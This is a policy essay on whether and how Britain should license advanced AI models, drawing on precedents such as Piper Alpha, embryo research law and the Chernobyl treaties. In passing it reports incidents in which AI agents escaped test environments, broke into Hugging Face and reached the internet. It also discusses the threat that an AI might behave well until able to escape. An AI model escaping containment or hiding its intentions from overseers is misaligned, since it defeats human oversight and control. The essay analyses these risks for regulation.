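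Britain has passed safety laws without waiting for a disaster, for gas supply and embryo research, but in both cases ministers knew fairly well what to require. Gas engineers understood why low pressure was dangerous, and a laboratory can tell when an embryo has reached the 14-day limit. There is no equally clear rule yet for deciding whether an AI model is safe.

### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the more careful cases against early licensing in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They would rather make society better able to withstand AI's harms than restrict who can build powerful models, because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. They also think governments should invest in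 reducing uncertainty about the risks. The essay predates the incidents of 2026, but those did not settle whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

Opponents of early licensing can also argue that regulators do not know what to require. Even Russell told Sinha that it is very difficult to say exactly what is safe. He would start by forbidding obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as AI systems breaking into other computers, but he concedes that this is hard in practice because nobody understands how the systems work. A licence based on today's tests could give people false confidence in a model that happens to pass them. Bad rules can also last a long time, as did the special rules for felt hats in Britain's old factory laws.

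Licensing may also protect the largest companies from competition. Nineteen offshore companies spent about £135 million preparing their safety cases, or about £7 million each. That would be a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it might not be for a new rival. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wants governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but "not as cover for entrenching US labs". The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would exempt companies that earn $500 million a year or less from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare start-ups, but a rival would face the full cost just as it became big enough to compete.

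A slow regulator could also delay useful products. England's Building Safety Regulator often took much longer than its 12-week target to approve new tall blocks. A similar wait for an AI model could hold up better defences against cyberattacks, or leave the model out of date before anyone could use it.

Governments can use existing law while they wait. Bommasani and Singer cite the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a computer worm onto the early internet in 1988. The United States had no law designed for the internet, so the courts applied the laws it had, as California is asking courts to do with OpenAI. But courts usually act after the harm. Bommasani and Singer also find a reason to act early in the internet's history, because early decisions about design and security shape a technology for decades and the chance to influence them may not last.

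The British record gives some support to the case for waiting. The embryo law came six years after the Warnock report, and meanwhile the Voluntary Licensing Authority showed that inspecting clinics was workable. Offshore oil is the counterexample. Burgoyne's committee recommended reform in 1980, the government left most of the old rules in place, and 167 people died on Piper Alpha in 1988.

Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Piper Alpha oil platform had not caused harm on that scale either until it exploded on the night of 6 July 1988.

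Governments may also wait for evidence that never reaches them. California says that OpenAI made public only a minority of the cases in which it lost control of agents. If ministers want evidence before they decide on licensing, they need the power to collect it. The best policy of waiting for evidence would require companies to report incidents and allow outside testing now, and would state in advance which results would justify licensing.

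### Why a warning shot may not work

Some people who expect severe AI risks hope that a smaller disaster will come first and persuade governments to act, but others in the same field think it is a mistake to count on one.

People may not agree that AI was responsible for a disaster. For example, an AI agent that buys electricity for a power company could contribute to a winter blackout in which several hundred people die of cold. The company might blame the weather, and the agent's developer might blame the company's settings. By the time an inquiry established the cause, most people would have stopped following the story.

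People may also blame the user rather than the technology. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they urgently needed to build better AI to defend against pandemics. The public might then support faster AI development. Similarly, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans in 1957, their government spent far more on science and rockets.

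If Anyone Builds It also compares AI companies with NASA. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three astronauts. NASA understood the craft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and it rebuilt the cabin. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

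This is a serious obstacle to repairing a model, but it matters less for making a law. Lord Cullen could not be certain what caused the leak on Piper Alpha, but he could show that Occidental managed its permits badly. An AI inquiry would likewise not need a complete theory of how the model worked to ask why staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alert.

The most worrying argument is that the warning may come too late. An AI system that could escape for good might also be clever enough to behave well until it was ready, so people would see failures only in weaker systems. Nobody can rule this out, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of a test environment and were still caught, which suggests that at least some dangerous abilities will show up before they become uncontrollable.

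*If Anyone Builds It* described the response to warning signs up to August 2025 as "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger. Ten House members from both parties cited the escapes in urging House leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders' office also cited them as a reason for his bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. But by late November, Congress had passed none of the proposals for compulsory audits, testing before release or powers to shut a model down, according to Tam, in *United States*.

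### Political will without a disaster

Voters and politicians may also become worried enough to act without a disaster. AI threatens lawmakers as well as everyone else, so they have a personal reason to take the danger seriously once they understand it. Governments understood the power of the atomic bomb, for example, before anyone had exploded one.

The American elections of November 2026 give this argument some support. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll does not distinguish voters who fear losing control of AI from those who fear higher electricity bills, and only the first group has an obvious reason to want models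 licensed. The Democrats won control of Congress, but President Trump can veto their bills.

The history of embryo research suggests another way political will could build. The threat of Enoch Powell's ban gave scientists a reason to accept licensing. The Sanders bill could have a similar effect on AI companies if they came to believe it might pass. The bill did not prompt Anthropic's proposal, which developed ideas the company had published in June. But AI now has opponents who can make their case without an accident, because they object to building superintelligence at all, as Powell's supporters objected to embryo research.

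Political will can also fade. In Gilman's account, Russell said the White House had quietly begun talking to AI companies about a regime like the FDA's approval of medicines, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. This was around the time the government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, three days after its release. It lifted the restrictions about two weeks later, and the accord Trump and the companies signed in September was voluntary.

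### Preparing before the opportunity comes

A government that is unsure whether a disaster will come can prepare for one by drafting a law. The draft would also be useful if public pressure built up without a disaster.

International law offers some evidence that preparation helps governments act quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft the treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to no such treaties because it released little radiation and mainly exposed problems that Americans could fix themselves.

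Ozone regulation followed a similar pattern. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and others reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals, after years of UN work and while the industry was developing substitutes. These are famous cases, so they have the same bias as any history that starts from successful laws. But they fit the British and American record, in which reforms that were already waiting moved fastest after a disaster.

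For AI, preparation would mean a draft bill, people who could judge a developer's evidence, and a tested way to stop a dangerous model. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international body with the power to halt AI development in an emergency. The body would hold regular drills to measure how long it took to stop a training run or withdraw a model. A national regulator could do the same. A drill might have shown in advance how slowly OpenAI would stop its training run after the escape in September 2026.

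China has started planning of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The paper recommends that China also require developers to commit in advance to particular safeguards for models that reach particular levels of ability. For instance, a company would decide now how to protect a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, rather than waiting until a test showed it had built such a model. The paper compares these commitments to a building code that prevents fires, rather than a fire escape.

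Preparing for licensing does not, however, guarantee that ministers will introduce it. After Flixborough, ministers had a recommendation for licensing and the legal power to carry it out, but chose a weaker system. An AI Act could similarly let ministers introduce licensing later, but they might never do so, just as governments never built a safety regime on the 1946 power to license atomic energy. A fixed start date in the Act would reduce this risk, because ministers would have to explain any delay.

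Preparing staff takes longer than preparing a bill. HSE's offshore division more than doubled in its first year, but in 1995 it was still behind its plan for accepting safety cases. Britain has a head start with AI because the AI Security Institute already employs people who test advanced models. They would need different skills to judge how a company is managed, and poor management was the central failure on Piper Alpha.

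### Whether the British route is open to AI

Lord Cullen's reforms built on the safety reports that CIMAH required. For AI, the closest equivalents are the frameworks and model reports that the EU and California require. A government could turn these into something like a safety case by also requiring, as Cullen's reforms did, that the company demonstrate safety and that a regulator accept the case before work starts.

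Requiring safety cases would be a bigger step for AI than it was for oil. Engineers could calculate how long a temporary refuge would withstand a fire, but there is no agreed method for calculating whether a model will try to escape. A safety case could begin with things outsiders can check, such as whether a test environment is isolated and who can stop a run at night. Before restarting its tests on 7 July, OpenAI would then have had to show how somebody had gained control of its shared service and why it could not happen again. A regulator might have shared OpenAI's belief that it had fixed the weaknesses, but would at least have had a reason to ask about the June alert.

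The railway and gas laws came from government plans to reorganise those industries. No government is planning to break up the AI companies, but control over AI is becoming more divided. MeriTalk reports that in Anthropic's three incidents, Claude models reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside companies. In such arrangements, each company may assume that the other has checked that the test environment is isolated, just as HSC feared gaps in responsibility for safety between Railtrack and the train operators. But AI companies divide this work through private contracts, so there is no handover date by which ministers must have rules ready.

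It may be better to attach conditions to data centres, because companies need planning permission and electricity for them. Crowell & Moring describe an American bill that would make data centres' tax benefits depend on meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. A law could add AI safety to such conditions, though it would not apply to a model that a company trained in another country.

An international agreement could also set a deadline. European directives led Britain to introduce safety reports for chemical sites and licences for train drivers. The planned Manchester summit in November 2027 gives ministers a date to work towards, but a Manchester Compact would probably not bind Britain as those directives did.

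### Laws that address only the last accident

A law made after a disaster may focus too narrowly on what has just happened. Requiring better isolation for tests would be an obvious and sensible response to the Hugging Face attack, but it would not stop someone from using a publicly available model to design a pathogen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments should plan for the aftermath of an AI emergency, so that they adopt "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches".

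British law has many narrow fixes, such as the Act on waste tips that followed the Aberfan disaster. Even the offshore rules, which are much broader, drew complaints in draft that they suited large platforms like Piper Alpha better than small ones.

A law written before any disaster can be too narrow as well, because legislators have to guess which danger matters most. The EU and California both use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide which rules apply. If smaller models become just as dangerous, those rules might not cover them.

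A general duty to identify every major hazard protects better against both mistakes. After Flixborough, Michael Foot's expert committee looked well beyond the plant that had exploded, which helps to explain why CIMAH covered far more than nylon factories. After an AI disaster, ministers would need to ask for a similarly broad review that included models not involved in the accident.
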